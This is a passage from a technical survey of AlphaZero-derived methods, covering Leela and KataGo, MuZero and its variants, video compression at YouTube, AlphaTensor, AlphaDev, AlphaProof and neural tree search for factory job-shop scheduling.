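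AlphaGo Zero also beat the version that had played Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. Much of the improvement came from the design of its network rather than the source of its training games. DeepMind measured the effect of design separately by training several networks on the same set of self-play games. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. The 100–0 result therefore does not prove, as is often claimed, that human knowledge had held the older program back.

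The experiments do show that training did not require human games. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. In chess, AlphaZero sometimes gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later.

### Replications

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so outsiders had to rebuild it to check the method. Volunteers led by Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, started Leela Chess Zero in January 2018. Leela used its supporters' home computers, rather than 5,000 chips in a data centre, to play games and send them to a central server. In April 2018 it entered the lowest division of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main public contest between chess programs, and won only one of its 28 games, because its opponent crashed. By February 2019 it had reached the final, which it lost to Stockfish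 50.5–49.5. It won the title later that year and again in 2020.

This is better evidence for the method than DeepMind's own matches, because the organisers set the conditions and Stockfish's developers could enter their latest version. It also shows that the method doesn't depend on anything peculiar to DeepMind's code. The method still required an enormous number of games, and by June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion against itself.

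In Go, Facebook's ELF OpenGo reached top strength after running on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. Wu trained KataGo from random play on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and it surpassed ELF with about one-fiftieth of the compute. The reduction came from several changes that each made the training games more informative.

One of them addresses a conflict in AlphaZero's design. Training the value takes many games, because each game provides only one result, while training the priors takes long searches. AlphaZero compromises by running 800 simulations for every move. KataGo at first ran a full search of 600 simulations on a randomly chosen quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. This averaged 225 simulations a move, so the same computing time produced more than twice as many games.

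Wu also gave the network more to learn from each result by having it predict the final owner of every point and the margin of victory. In Go, the player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so the owners of the points determine the result. If a player loses because of one misjudged corner, z alone doesn't show which part of the position caused the loss, but the list of owners does. Wu concludes that, more generally, predicting the components of a result can speed up learning of the result itself.

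The ownership prediction and some of KataGo's inputs are specific to Go, and Wu's tests showed that both helped. AlphaZero avoided such knowledge, which made it general but also meant that training took more computation. Wu also brought back a test that AlphaZero had dropped, requiring a new network to win at least half of 200 games against the current one before replacing it.

### The strongest programs in 2026

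KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). It learned by self-play and chose its moves by tree search, as AlphaZero did, but with Wu's additions. Although training had become more efficient, KataGo's later networks were trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with the 513 it needed to overtake its predecessors.

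In chess, by contrast, Stockfish has won every TCEC season since mid-2020. It beat a newcomer called Reckless 59–41 in the final of early 2026, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela, the entrant most closely related to AlphaZero, missed the final after scoring 31 points in the qualifying division, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34 (Chessdom, *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*).

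Stockfish still uses the older approach, alpha-beta search, and relies on speed. On the most powerful hardware, version 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions a second, according to the Stockfish team. But its evaluation network owes a great deal to self-play. The network is small enough to run on ordinary processors, and it learns from positions that other programs have already evaluated. Much of this data comes from Leela, and the Stockfish team called it "essential" when it released version 17. For version 19, also released in 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network.

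Stockfish, the best chess program of 2026, therefore learns from Leela, which was itself trained by AlphaZero's method. Leela's large network is too slow for Stockfish's kind of search, but a small network that is fast enough can be trained on its evaluations. By late 2024, Leela's developers were similarly training most of its new networks on data from earlier self-play runs, without starting again from random play.

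## Planning when the rules are unknown or outcomes are random

AlphaZero's search needs exact rules, which nobody can write down for a furnace or a packaging line. Between 2019 and 2022, DeepMind developed versions of AlphaZero that don't need exact rules, predictable outcomes or a finite list of moves. The first was MuZero, which learns its own model.

### Learning a model from play

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

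| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of a video game and the actions taken | A *hidden state*, which is a large set of numbers |
| Dynamics | A hidden state and an action | The next hidden state and the immediate reward |
| Prediction | A hidden state | Priors for the actions and a value, as in AlphaZero |

At the start of a search, the representation function turns the current observations into the hidden state at the root. From then on, the dynamics function replaces the rules. When a simulation reaches a new branch, the dynamics function computes the hidden state it leads to, and the prediction function evaluates that state. The rest of the search works much as in AlphaZero, except that it also adds up the rewards predicted along the way.

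MuZero trains all three functions together on recorded games. Suppose it picks the 40th position of a game. The representation function encodes that position, and the dynamics function then applies the next five moves that the players actually made, without access to the positions that resulted. At every step, training brings the predicted priors closer to the visit shares from the search at that point in the game, and the predicted reward closer to the real one. In board games, the target for the value is the final result. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the target is the discounted reward over the next n steps plus the search's own estimate of what follows:

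z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Here the u's are the rewards received, and ν is the value that the search found n steps later.

This training does not require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. An Atari image contains 27,648 numbers, most of which have no effect on the score. A model trained to redraw the image would have to get the scenery right, and might neglect a bullet a few pixels wide. MuZero's model only has to get the rewards, values and priors right. However, an engineer cannot interpret the hidden state directly. It may also leave out anything that did not affect the reward used in training, so a plant's operators might have to retrain the model if their priorities changed.

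MuZero searches with a learned model instead of the rules, but it still depends on the rules in two ways. It needs a list of legal moves for the current position, although not for positions deeper in the tree, because the network soon learns to give illegal moves low priors. More importantly, it learns from real games, which require an environment that applies the rules correctly.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go with a smaller network. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free. MuZero needed 20 billion frames to reach that score, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play. A version that reused old games by searching them again with the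 latest network reached a median of 731% after 200 million frames.

It is less clear that looking ahead caused MuZero's success on Atari, where longer searches had little effect on the trained program's performance. When DeepMind replaced MuZero's training method with a model-free one in Ms. Pac-Man, the program learned more slowly and ended up much weaker. But Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) matched MuZero's Atari results with *Muesli*, a program that learns a model during training and chooses its actions without deep search.

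### What chance does to a search tree

MuZero's dynamics function gives one next state for each action. To see why this causes trouble, imagine a machine that earns 8 per shift at normal speed. At high speed it runs smoothly 80% of the time and otherwise starts to jam. The operator can see which has happened, and then decides whether to carry on or to stop and clean the machine:

| Response at high speed | Smooth (80%) | Jamming (20%) |
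|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | −40 |
| Stop and clean | 0 | −5 |

A search that considers only the likeliest outcome assigns high speed a value of 10 and chooses it. But high speed earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 when the operator responds correctly each time, so normal speed is better.

Blending the two outcomes into a single average state undervalues high speed, because the planner then has to choose one response for both. The better response, carrying on, is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. If normal speed earned 5 instead of 8, this planner would wrongly reject high speed.

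A model that learns from records can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the operator carried on only when the machine was running smoothly. Every record of "high speed, then carry on" shows a reward of 10, so a model with one next state per action learns to predict 10 for that sequence. The search therefore chooses it, even though deciding to carry on cannot prevent a jam.

Stochastic MuZero avoids these errors by separating the decision from the chance event. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) describes how the program first computes an *afterstate*, the situation after the action but before chance has intervened. In the example, the operator has set the machine to high speed but nobody knows yet whether it will jam. The search tree therefore alternates between decision nodes, where the program picks an action with the usual selection rule, and chance nodes,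 where it draws an outcome at random using the probabilities that the network predicts. In about 80 of every 100 simulations that try high speed, the machine runs smoothly, and in the other 20 it jams. The search can plan a separate response to each outcome, and its average for high speed moves towards 7.

Stochastic MuZero does not need to be given a list of possible outcomes. During training, an extra network assigns what happened next one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict each code's probability from the afterstate. Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, had already searched over actions and learned codes in a similar way. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero used 21 codes, which is the number of different rolls of two dice. In Go it used one, and played as well as MuZero. It also beat the best earlier programs at 2048, a puzzle in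 which new tiles appear at random, although those programs had an exact simulator of the game.

Chance makes the search tree grow much faster. A backgammon player has about 20 legal moves for each of the 21 possible rolls, or about 420 combinations a turn and 74 million over three turns. GNU Backgammon's strongest setting examines several million positions to choose a move. Stochastic MuZero outperformed it with a far smaller, more selective search.

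### Continuous settings

AlphaZero's network gives a probability to every move on a fixed list, but a valve can be opened by any amount. An engineer could allow only ten positions per valve, but six valves would then have a million combinations.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) solved this with Sampled MuZero. Its network can output a bell curve over valve settings, centred for example on 40% open. At each new node, the program draws a small number of settings from this curve, perhaps 20, and searches only those. Training then moves the curve towards the settings that did well in the search.

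If the network gives settings near 40% three times the probability of settings near 60%, about three times as many draws will fall near 40%. Giving each of those draws a prior three times as high would count the difference twice, so Sampled MuZero divides each prior by the probability of drawing that setting. In the simplest case, this gives every draw equal weight. Hubert and colleagues proved that, with this kind of correction, the results approach those of a search over all possible actions as the number of draws increases.

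The program can plan well by sampling only a small share of the possible moves. In Go, a version that sampled 50 of the 362 moves at each position in its search played almost as well as one that considered them all. The program also learned to control a simulated human body with 56 controls, using less than a tenth of the practice that earlier methods needed.

Hubert and colleagues then tried a set of simulated control tasks with added complications, such as delays, randomness and incomplete information. The maximum score is 1,000:

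| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 861 | 517 | 245 |
| Two-legged walker | 960 | 449 | 71 |
| Four-legged walker | 987 | 946 | 348 |
| Humanoid | 289 | 109 | 1 |

Sampled MuZero beat the three other programs on every easy and medium task. At the hard level it was clearly ahead only on the pole task, and no program learned to move the humanoid at all. These complications are routine in a factory, so the drop in performance from easy to hard tasks is probably a better guide to industrial performance than the results in Go.

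### Fewer simulations and less data

A controller that has to act every few milliseconds can't run 800 simulations before each action. With only a few simulations, AlphaZero's search may not visit every move at the root, and *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) points out that it may then fail to improve the network.

The remedy, Gumbel MuZero, draws a set of different candidate moves at random, favouring those with high priors, and holds a knockout competition between them. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round. The best eight then get two each, the best four of those get four each, and the last two get eight each. The program plays the winner. It also trains the network on the values the search found instead of on visit counts. According to *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024), Gumbel MuZero can learn reliably with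 as few as two simulations per move.

In industry, the amount of practice MuZero needs is a bigger obstacle. A common test allows a program about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where a human scores 1, MuZero's median under these conditions is only 0.23. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which raised the median to 1.09. In one change that partly reverses MuZero's approach, EfficientZero is trained to bring each predicted hidden state closer to the one that the representation function computes from the next real screen. This gives the model something to learn from at every step, even though rewards are often rare.

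*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combined this with Gumbel search and continuous actions. The program reached a median of 1.29 on Atari and needed only 32 simulations per decision. It also beat DreamerV3, a leading general-purpose program that learns from imagined sequences of events, on 50 of 66 tasks, all of them video games or simulations. Despite these averages, it failed completely at some games. It scored nothing in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, and 100 points in Private Eye, compared with the human's 69,571.

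### When the learned model is wrong

A search feeds the model's predictions back into the model, so errors build up. Suppose a model of a machine is off by 1% of the operating range at every step. The total error also depends on what the machine does with a small deviation:

| Effect of each step on an existing deviation | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 20% | 3.4% | 4.9% |
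| Leaves it unchanged | 5% | 20% |
| Enlarges it by 20% | 7.4% | 187% |

A model that is good enough for a process that settles down by itself can therefore be useless after 20 steps for one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues suspect that this makes DreamerV3's look-ahead of 15 steps too long. They also derived an upper limit on the error of values computed by search, and this limit shrinks to zero as the model becomes exact. Early in training, when the model is still poor, EfficientZero V2 bases its targets on rewards it has actually received instead of these values.

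Model errors do more harm when a planner picks the option with the highest estimate. If 20 settings are all worth exactly 0 and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.9 on average. With 1,000 settings, it will be about 3.2. The planner picks that setting because the model overestimates it. A more thorough search compares more options, so it is more likely to find the model's worst overestimates.

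MuZero has some protection against errors building up in its learned model. It trains the model over five steps at a time, so training penalises errors that build up over those steps. The priors keep most of the search among familiar actions, and MuZero replaces its predicted state with one computed from each new observation. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about a tenth of a second, yet it matched a program that was given the exact rules when both searched for ten seconds. In Atari, scores fell slightly when the search went far beyond 100 simulations.

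MuZero also corrects its model through practice. If it overestimates a move, it plays the move, gets a bad result and learns from it. This does no harm in a game, but the operators of an industrial plant would have to try the bad setting on real equipment, unless they could train the system on a simulator, which would have its own errors.

### Compressing videos for YouTube

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats MuZero as part of a larger family of systems that plan with a learned model, and suggests using its stochastic version for wireless networks, where users move unpredictably. Outside games, Kemmerling and colleagues found that tree search guided by a network usually beat model-free methods and plain tree search in the studies that compared them. They warned that researchers may not publish failures, so this evidence needs some caution.

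DeepMind's first use of MuZero outside research was in video compression. YouTube compresses many of its videos in a format called VP9. For each frame, the encoder chooses a *quantisation parameter*, a whole number from 0 to 255. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more bits. The aim is to get the best picture quality without exceeding a target *bitrate*, the number of bits per second of video.

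The encoder's choices depend on each other. If a video starts with someone talking and ends with sports highlights, bits used on the first half are unavailable for the second, where they matter more. The encoder also builds frames from other frames, so one poor frame can lower the quality of those that refer to it. There is no formula for these effects, so Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) let MuZero learn them in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*.

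Designing the reward was the difficult part. A common way to handle a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for exceeding it, but no single penalty suits every video and bitrate. When the team tried this, the resulting program needed more than three times as many bits as the standard encoder for the same quality.

*Self-competition* worked better. For each combination of video and target, the program keeps a running average of its past picture quality and of how far it exceeded the target. Each new attempt earns +1 or −1 against that average. If either the attempt or the average is over the target, the smaller excess wins. Otherwise, the higher quality wins. For example, if the target is 512 kilobits per second and the average is 530, an attempt at 520 wins even if the picture is worse. Once the program stays within the limit, it can win only by improving the picture. As in self-play,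 the standard rises with the program's ability, and an easy video has a higher standard than a hard one. However, the program has to encode every video several times at each target before the average means much, so the method may not scale to very large collections.

MuZero trained on 20,000 short clips, using 200 simulations per decision, and encoded 400 million frames. This was practical because the encoder is a program, so MuZero could practise on the encoder itself, 3,000 processor cores could run it in parallel, and a badly compressed clip did no harm. The network also had to predict the quality and size of the last frame and of the finished video. The team found these predictions crucial for learning how the encoder behaves, much as predicting the owner of each point helped KataGo.

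For the final test, the team switched the search off, because choosing a parameter has to be quick. The program simply took the number that its policy network rated highest. It encoded 3,062 five-second clips at nine target bitrates each. A second version, which also got credit for using fewer bits, did better on most measures:

| | Standard encoder | MuZero | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal quality (pixel error) | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
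| Bits saved at equal quality (VMAF, a measure of perceived quality) | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Videos over the target | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Videos more than 5% over the target | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The saving is much smaller when measured by perceived quality, probably because the reward was based on pixel error. The team suggests that the reward could use other quality measures instead.

YouTube then used the system for part of its live traffic. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that the system reduced the bitrate by 4% on average across a large and varied set of videos. That is less than the 6.28% in the tests, which covered only short clips at one low resolution. Anton Zhernov, one of the developers, told Fortune (2022) that it was "one tiny step into the real world". By June 2023, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev*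 (2023), MuZero was also helping to decide how the encoder groups frames and which ones it uses as references. The company said this saved more bits but did not say how many.

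## Replacing the opponent with a score: algorithm design and factory scheduling

Most practical optimisation problems, such as packing a container, planning a delivery route or scheduling a workshop, have no opponent, and neither did MuZero's video encoding. AlphaZero's search is easy to adapt to these problems because a tree with one player is simpler than a tree with two. Its training is harder to adapt. In chess, self-play provides practice at the right level and the rules determine who won, so a designer without an opponent has to find substitutes for both.

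### Turning a score into a win or a loss

A chess game is scored −1, 0 or +1, but a schedule is scored by how long it takes, so the choice of time unit affects the search. AlphaZero's selection rule adds an exploration bonus, usually a few points at most, to each move's average value. If two plans take 700 and 750 hours, their values differ by 50 when measured in hours, which is so much larger than the bonus that the program hardly explores. The same difference is less than 0.006 when measured in years, so the bonus far outweighs it.

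MuZero rescales the values during each search so that the best found so far is 1 and the worst is 0. The search then no longer depends on the score's units, but the network still has to predict results accurately enough to rank the options. Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* that this can be difficult late in training, when the remaining improvements are small. For example, a network whose predictions are off by 2% can tell a 700-hour plan from a 750-hour one, but not from a 703-hour one.

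A fixed target, such as finishing within 720 hours, would give a clear win or loss, but like an opponent of fixed strength, it would be too hard at first and too easy later. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) therefore had the program compete with its own recent scores.

One test problem was to pack rectangles into the smallest possible bin. The rectangles came from cutting up a 10 × 10 square, so the width and height of a perfect packing add up to 20. The score is 20 divided by the width plus height of the program's bin, so a 10 × 11 bin scores about 0.95. The program keeps its latest 250 scores and sets a threshold that only a quarter of them exceed. A new packing earns +1 if it beats the threshold and −1 if it falls short. A network might easily miss the difference between 0.95 and a perfect 1, but that difference can now separate a loss from a win. If an imperfect score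 equals the threshold, the reward is +1 or −1 with equal chance, because otherwise the program could keep earning +1 by repeating its usual result.

With ten items, this version learned faster and packed better than one trained on the plain score. A threshold at the middle of the recent scores worked better on problems with 20 to 50 items. Laterre and colleagues also ran Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, for about as long as their program took. Gurobi found the best packing for ten items. With more items, it sometimes struggled to find any valid packing within the five-minute limit, and the learned program beat it.

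A single threshold works only if all the problems are about equally hard. If the threshold is 0.95 and the best possible packing of some set of rectangles scores 0.90, the program gets −1 even when it finds that packing. Keeping a separate record for every problem, as MuZero did for every video clip, helps only if the program attempts each problem many times.

Pirnay and colleagues solved this by creating an opponent that works on the same problem. In their travelling-salesman test, two players get the same map and take turns adding a city to their own routes, and the shorter route wins. The learner uses tree search, while its opponent, the best earlier version of the program, picks the city its network rates highest. The value network receives both unfinished routes and predicts which player will win, so it doesn't have to predict a route's length.

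On maps with 100 cities, the learner's routes were 3.2% longer than the shortest possible. A version trained on plain scores produced routes that were 27% too long, even with twice as many simulations. Another version had to beat only the earlier program's final route length and had no access to that program's unfinished routes. It failed to improve early in training, and its routes ended up 44% too long. Even the 3.2% result is modest by conventional standards, because Concorde, a specialised solver, found the exact shortest routes.

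A win-or-lose result also leaves out the size of the margin. A scheduler that saves an hour on each of nine plans and loses 20 hours on the tenth wins 90% of its games but takes 11 hours longer overall than its opponent. Pirnay and colleagues limit this risk by comparing total scores on a fixed set of problems before a new version replaces the opponent.

### The best result or the average

The search can also change when there is no opponent. AlphaZero averages the results below each move because the opponent may not play the moves that lead to the best one. A lone planner whose actions have predictable effects can carry out the best plan it has found. A branch with nine terrible schedules and one excellent one has a poor average, but the planner can still use the excellent schedule.

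In their review of applications outside games, Kemmerling and colleagues describe a protein-folding program whose final answers were usually worse than the best ones it had found during the search. The program chose the moves that the search had visited most, and the search had not visited the best branch often enough. Some researchers replace the average in the selection rule with the best value seen so far, and others store the best complete solution and return that. Neither method is safe when outcomes are random, because the best result may have been luck. In the earlier example of the machine that sometimes jams, a planner that counted only the best outcome would always choose high speed.

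### AlphaTensor and exact checking

A single-player score is easiest to trust when a computer can check every solution exactly. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) applied AlphaZero's method to one such problem, finding faster ways to multiply matrices. Matrices are tables of numbers, and neural networks and scientific programs multiply them constantly. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven, though it uses more additions. Applied twice, his method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

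Savings like this come from combining terms. The sum ac + ad + bc + bd takes four multiplications as written, but (a + b)(c + d) gives the same result with one. A grid can represent this sum, with rows for a and b, columns for c and d, and a 1 in each cell whose product the answer needs. The product (a + b)(c + d) covers all four cells, so subtracting it leaves only zeros. The grid for matrix multiplication has a third dimension, which shows which entry of the answer each product belongs to. For 4 × 4 matrices, the grid measures 16 × 16 × 16.

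DeepMind's AlphaTensor starts each game from such a grid. Each move specifies one multiplication: which entries of the first matrix to add up, which entries of the second, and which entries of the answer receive the product. The program then subtracts the move's contribution from the grid. Once only zeros remain, the moves form a provably correct algorithm.

AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so an algorithm with 47 multiplications scores −47. If it reaches the move limit before finishing, it loses at least one more point for each move it would still have needed. There are usually more than 10¹² possible moves, so AlphaTensor considers only a sample, as Sampled MuZero does.

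AlphaTensor trained partly on puzzles built backwards from their solutions. Finding the moves that clear a grid is very hard, but choosing random moves and adding up their contributions is easy, and it produces a puzzle with a known solution. The team generated five million of these. Training on them together with the real problem worked much better than training on either alone, although the random grids have different properties from the real ones. The program also played each problem in about 100,000 mathematically equivalent forms and needed to succeed in only one. Training took a week, with 1,600 copies of the program playing games in parallel.

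AlphaTensor improved on the best known algorithms for several sizes of matrix. For a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 matrix, it cut the count from 80 multiplications to 76. Its best-known result, for 4 × 4 matrices, holds only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0:

| Multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices | Strassen's method, 1969 | AlphaTensor, 2022 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
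| Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Ordinary numbers | 49 | 49 | 48 |

The October 2026 figures come from *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026). The first algorithm with 48 multiplications came from Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models write and revise programs. That algorithm used complex numbers, but *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for them soon afterwards.

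The version that Dumas and colleagues use multiplies some entries by ½. AlphaTensor could not have found it, because its moves for ordinary arithmetic used only the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Fawzi and colleagues had warned that a fixed set of coefficients might exclude efficient algorithms. The rules of chess define every legal move, but AlphaTensor's designers had to choose which moves to allow, and their choice excluded a better solution.

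The number of multiplications is also an imperfect measure of speed, since additions take time too. Dumas and colleagues reduced the other operations in the 48-multiplication algorithm from 315 to 204. For large n × n matrices, the algorithm then needs roughly 7.4 × n^2.79 operations in total, compared with 6 × n^2.81 for an improved version of Strassen's method. By these formulas, it needs fewer operations than Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about a million rows. More elaborate versions of both methods lower that threshold to about 4,500 rows.

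Fawzi and colleagues showed that changing the reward could address this. They subtracted the measured running time from each finished algorithm's score, and AlphaTensor found algorithms for large matrices that ran faster than Strassen's on a graphics processor and on Google's TPU. These used more additions than Strassen's, but in a form the software could combine efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one chip did less well on the other. The program received no information about the hardware beyond the measured times, so the approach could work for a machine that nobody can describe in equations, provided that each measurement is quick and harmless.

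### AlphaDev and AlphaProof

*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) describes AlphaDev, which writes short sorting programs. Each move adds one processor instruction. The reward depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and on how short or fast it is. For a list of three items, a computer can check the program on every possible order. AlphaDev could use measured running time, whereas earlier methods often relied on indirect estimates of speed.

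AlphaDev's program for sorting three items had 17 instructions, one fewer than the previous best. Software that sorts long lists calls these small programs repeatedly, so Google DeepMind (2023) emphasised the value of improving code that runs trillions of times a day. The speed gains were up to 70% for lists of five items but only about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Within two months, the programmer Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster program for three items.

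AlphaProof applies the method to mathematical proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A move is one proof step, and a proof counts only if Lean accepts it. Each step subtracts a point, so shorter proofs score higher.

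To train AlphaProof, the team used a language model to translate a large collection of problems into Lean, which produced millions of formal problems of varying difficulty. When AlphaProof gets stuck on a hard problem, it generates variants and trains on those, starting with the ones it can solve. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems reached silver-medal level, although AlphaProof took up to three days and contestants get nine hours. A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores within the contestants' time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. As of late 2026, olympiad problems are no longer a hard test for the best AI systems.

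### Scheduling two jobs on two machines

A factory schedule is also easy to score, but how it turns out in practice depends on events the planner cannot control. In the standard *job-shop problem*, each job consists of operations that must run in a fixed order on particular machines. Each machine handles one operation at a time, and the aim is usually to finish the last job as early as possible.

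Suppose job A needs machine 1 for three hours and then machine 2 for two. Job B needs machine 2 for two hours and then machine 1 for four. The important decision is which job goes first on machine 1.

If A goes first on machine 1, it runs there until hour 3 while B uses machine 2. B then runs on machine 1 until hour 7, and A finishes on machine 2 in the meantime, so both jobs are done after 7 hours. If B goes first on machine 1, that machine stands idle until B arrives from machine 2 at hour 2. B finishes at hour 6, and A then runs on machine 1 until hour 9 and on machine 2 until hour 11.

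If A's material arrives five hours late, the better order changes:

| First on machine 1 | Material on time | Material five hours late |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 7 hours | 12 hours |
| Job B | 11 hours | 11 hours |

If the material is late, putting A first leaves machine 1 idle until hour 5, and B cannot start on it until hour 8. With B first, the delay adds no time, because machine 1 is not free for A until hour 6 anyway. B first becomes the better order when the delay exceeds four hours. A planner who has to fix the order in advance should still choose A first unless the five-hour delay is more than 80% likely. A planner who can wait for news does better, finishing in 7 hours if the material is on time and 11 if it is late.

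The simple rule of never leaving a machine idle when a job is waiting for it also achieves this. But suppose the material arrives two and a half hours late. Under the rule, B starts on machine 1 at hour 2, and the work takes 11 hours. Keeping machine 1 idle for another half-hour and running A first reduces this to 9.5 hours. A search that looks ahead can find this plan if it has the right arrival time.

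Trying every order is impractical in real workshops. Six jobs on six machines already allow up to (6!)⁶, or about 10¹⁷, combinations of orders, although many of them are impossible to carry out.

### Which parts of AlphaZero help with scheduling

Kemmerling, Abdelrazeq and Schmitt (2024), in *Solving Job Shop Problems with Neural Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested which parts of AlphaZero's design are useful for this problem. At each move, their program picks a job and places that job's next operation in the earliest available slot. Once the schedule is complete, the program receives a reward equal to minus the *gap*, which is how much longer the schedule is than the best possible one, as a percentage. If the best possible schedule takes 100 hours and the program's takes 104, the gap is 4% and the reward is −0.04.

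The team trained 2,160 versions of the program on problems with six jobs and six machines. The versions combined five selection rules, four limits on which moves enter the tree, three ways of evaluating a position, four search lengths and nine settings for training. For comparison, the team also tested two simple rules and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used model-free method:

| Average gap to the optimum | 6 jobs, 6 machines | 15 jobs, 15 machines |
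|---|---|---|
| Best version with tree search | 4.1% | 17.9% |
| PPO | 16.7% | 33.5% |
| Shortest operation first | 16.1% | 26.9% |
| Longest operation first | 21.7% | 37.7% |

The lead over PPO is large, but the comparison somewhat favours tree search. The 4.1% gap comes from the best of 2,160 tree search versions, chosen by its results on the test problems, while PPO ran mostly on default settings. That advantage probably explains little of the difference, since the best of 24 versions in an earlier experiment had a gap of 4.3%.

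How the program evaluated positions mattered most. Using a value network, as AlphaZero does, gave an average gap about 15 percentage points larger than using rollouts. On the smaller problems, even random rollouts did as well as rollouts guided by the trained policy.

One reason is that a rollout is more informative here than in chess. The result of a random chess game may depend on blunders that no competent opponent would make, whereas finishing a schedule at random still produces a valid schedule with an exact length. Rollouts are also short here, with at most 36 decisions. The value networks also had little data to learn from, since each version trained on 1,200 schedules, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million chess games. The experiment therefore shows that rollouts work better when there is little training data, but leaves open whether a value network would catch up if it had more.

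The networks still helped. Using the value network for a first estimate of each new branch, and rollouts for the actual evaluation, gave good results with much less computation than running rollouts from every new branch. On the larger problems, rollouts guided by the trained policy did better than random ones, especially in very short searches. But without any search, the trained policies were generally worse than PPO's. Most of the benefit came from searching while making the schedule, and the length of the searches in training hardly mattered.

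This is convenient for a factory, because a planner can use whatever time is available, whether a second or an hour. However, the reward requires the optimal schedule length for every training problem, so someone has to solve each problem with another method first. Kemmerling and colleagues concede that this makes the reward unsuitable for practical use, and suggest trying competition with past results.

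Pirnay and colleagues had already tried it on ten well-known test problems of each size:

| Average gap to the best known schedule | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 20 jobs, 20 machines | 30 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain score | 29.0% | 27.5% | 34.4% |
| Against an earlier version's final result | 17.8% | 191.9% | 222.1% |
| Against an earlier version, move by move | 16.6% | 21.3% | 30.6% |

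Competing against a single number worked on the smallest problems and failed completely on larger ones. Competing move by move was the best method at every size, even though it used half as many simulations as the other methods. Gaps of 17% to 31% leave the program far behind the methods that produced the best known schedules, though Pirnay and colleagues did not aim to build the best possible scheduler.

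### Comparisons with stronger methods

Beating a simple rule has some value because workshops use such rules. *Sheet-Metal Production Scheduling Using AlphaGo Zero* (Rinciog, Mieth and colleagues, 2020) explains that sheet-metal factories have planning software, but unforeseen events quickly make its plans obsolete. Shop-floor staff therefore often schedule jobs day by day, for instance by prioritising the one with the earliest due date.

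In this kind of factory, workers cut parts from metal sheets, bend them and assemble them into products. Grouping parts well on a sheet saves metal but may delay an urgent order. The study's score is the value of the products, reduced for lateness, minus the cost of the metal. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalise a delay compared with a wasted sheet, and a program is likely to neglect anything the score leaves out, such as machine servicing that can be postponed.

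Rather than starting from random play, the team first trained the program to imitate the due-date rule, until it agreed with 90% of the rule's decisions, and then ran reinforcement learning for five days. The program used only six simulations per decision, compared with AlphaZero's 800. After the imitation stage, the due-date rule still did better than the program in a small test on 30 simulated problems. After reinforcement learning, the program had the highest average score on 80 simulated problems and found the best schedule most often, but Kemmerling and colleagues describe the improvement over the rule as marginal.

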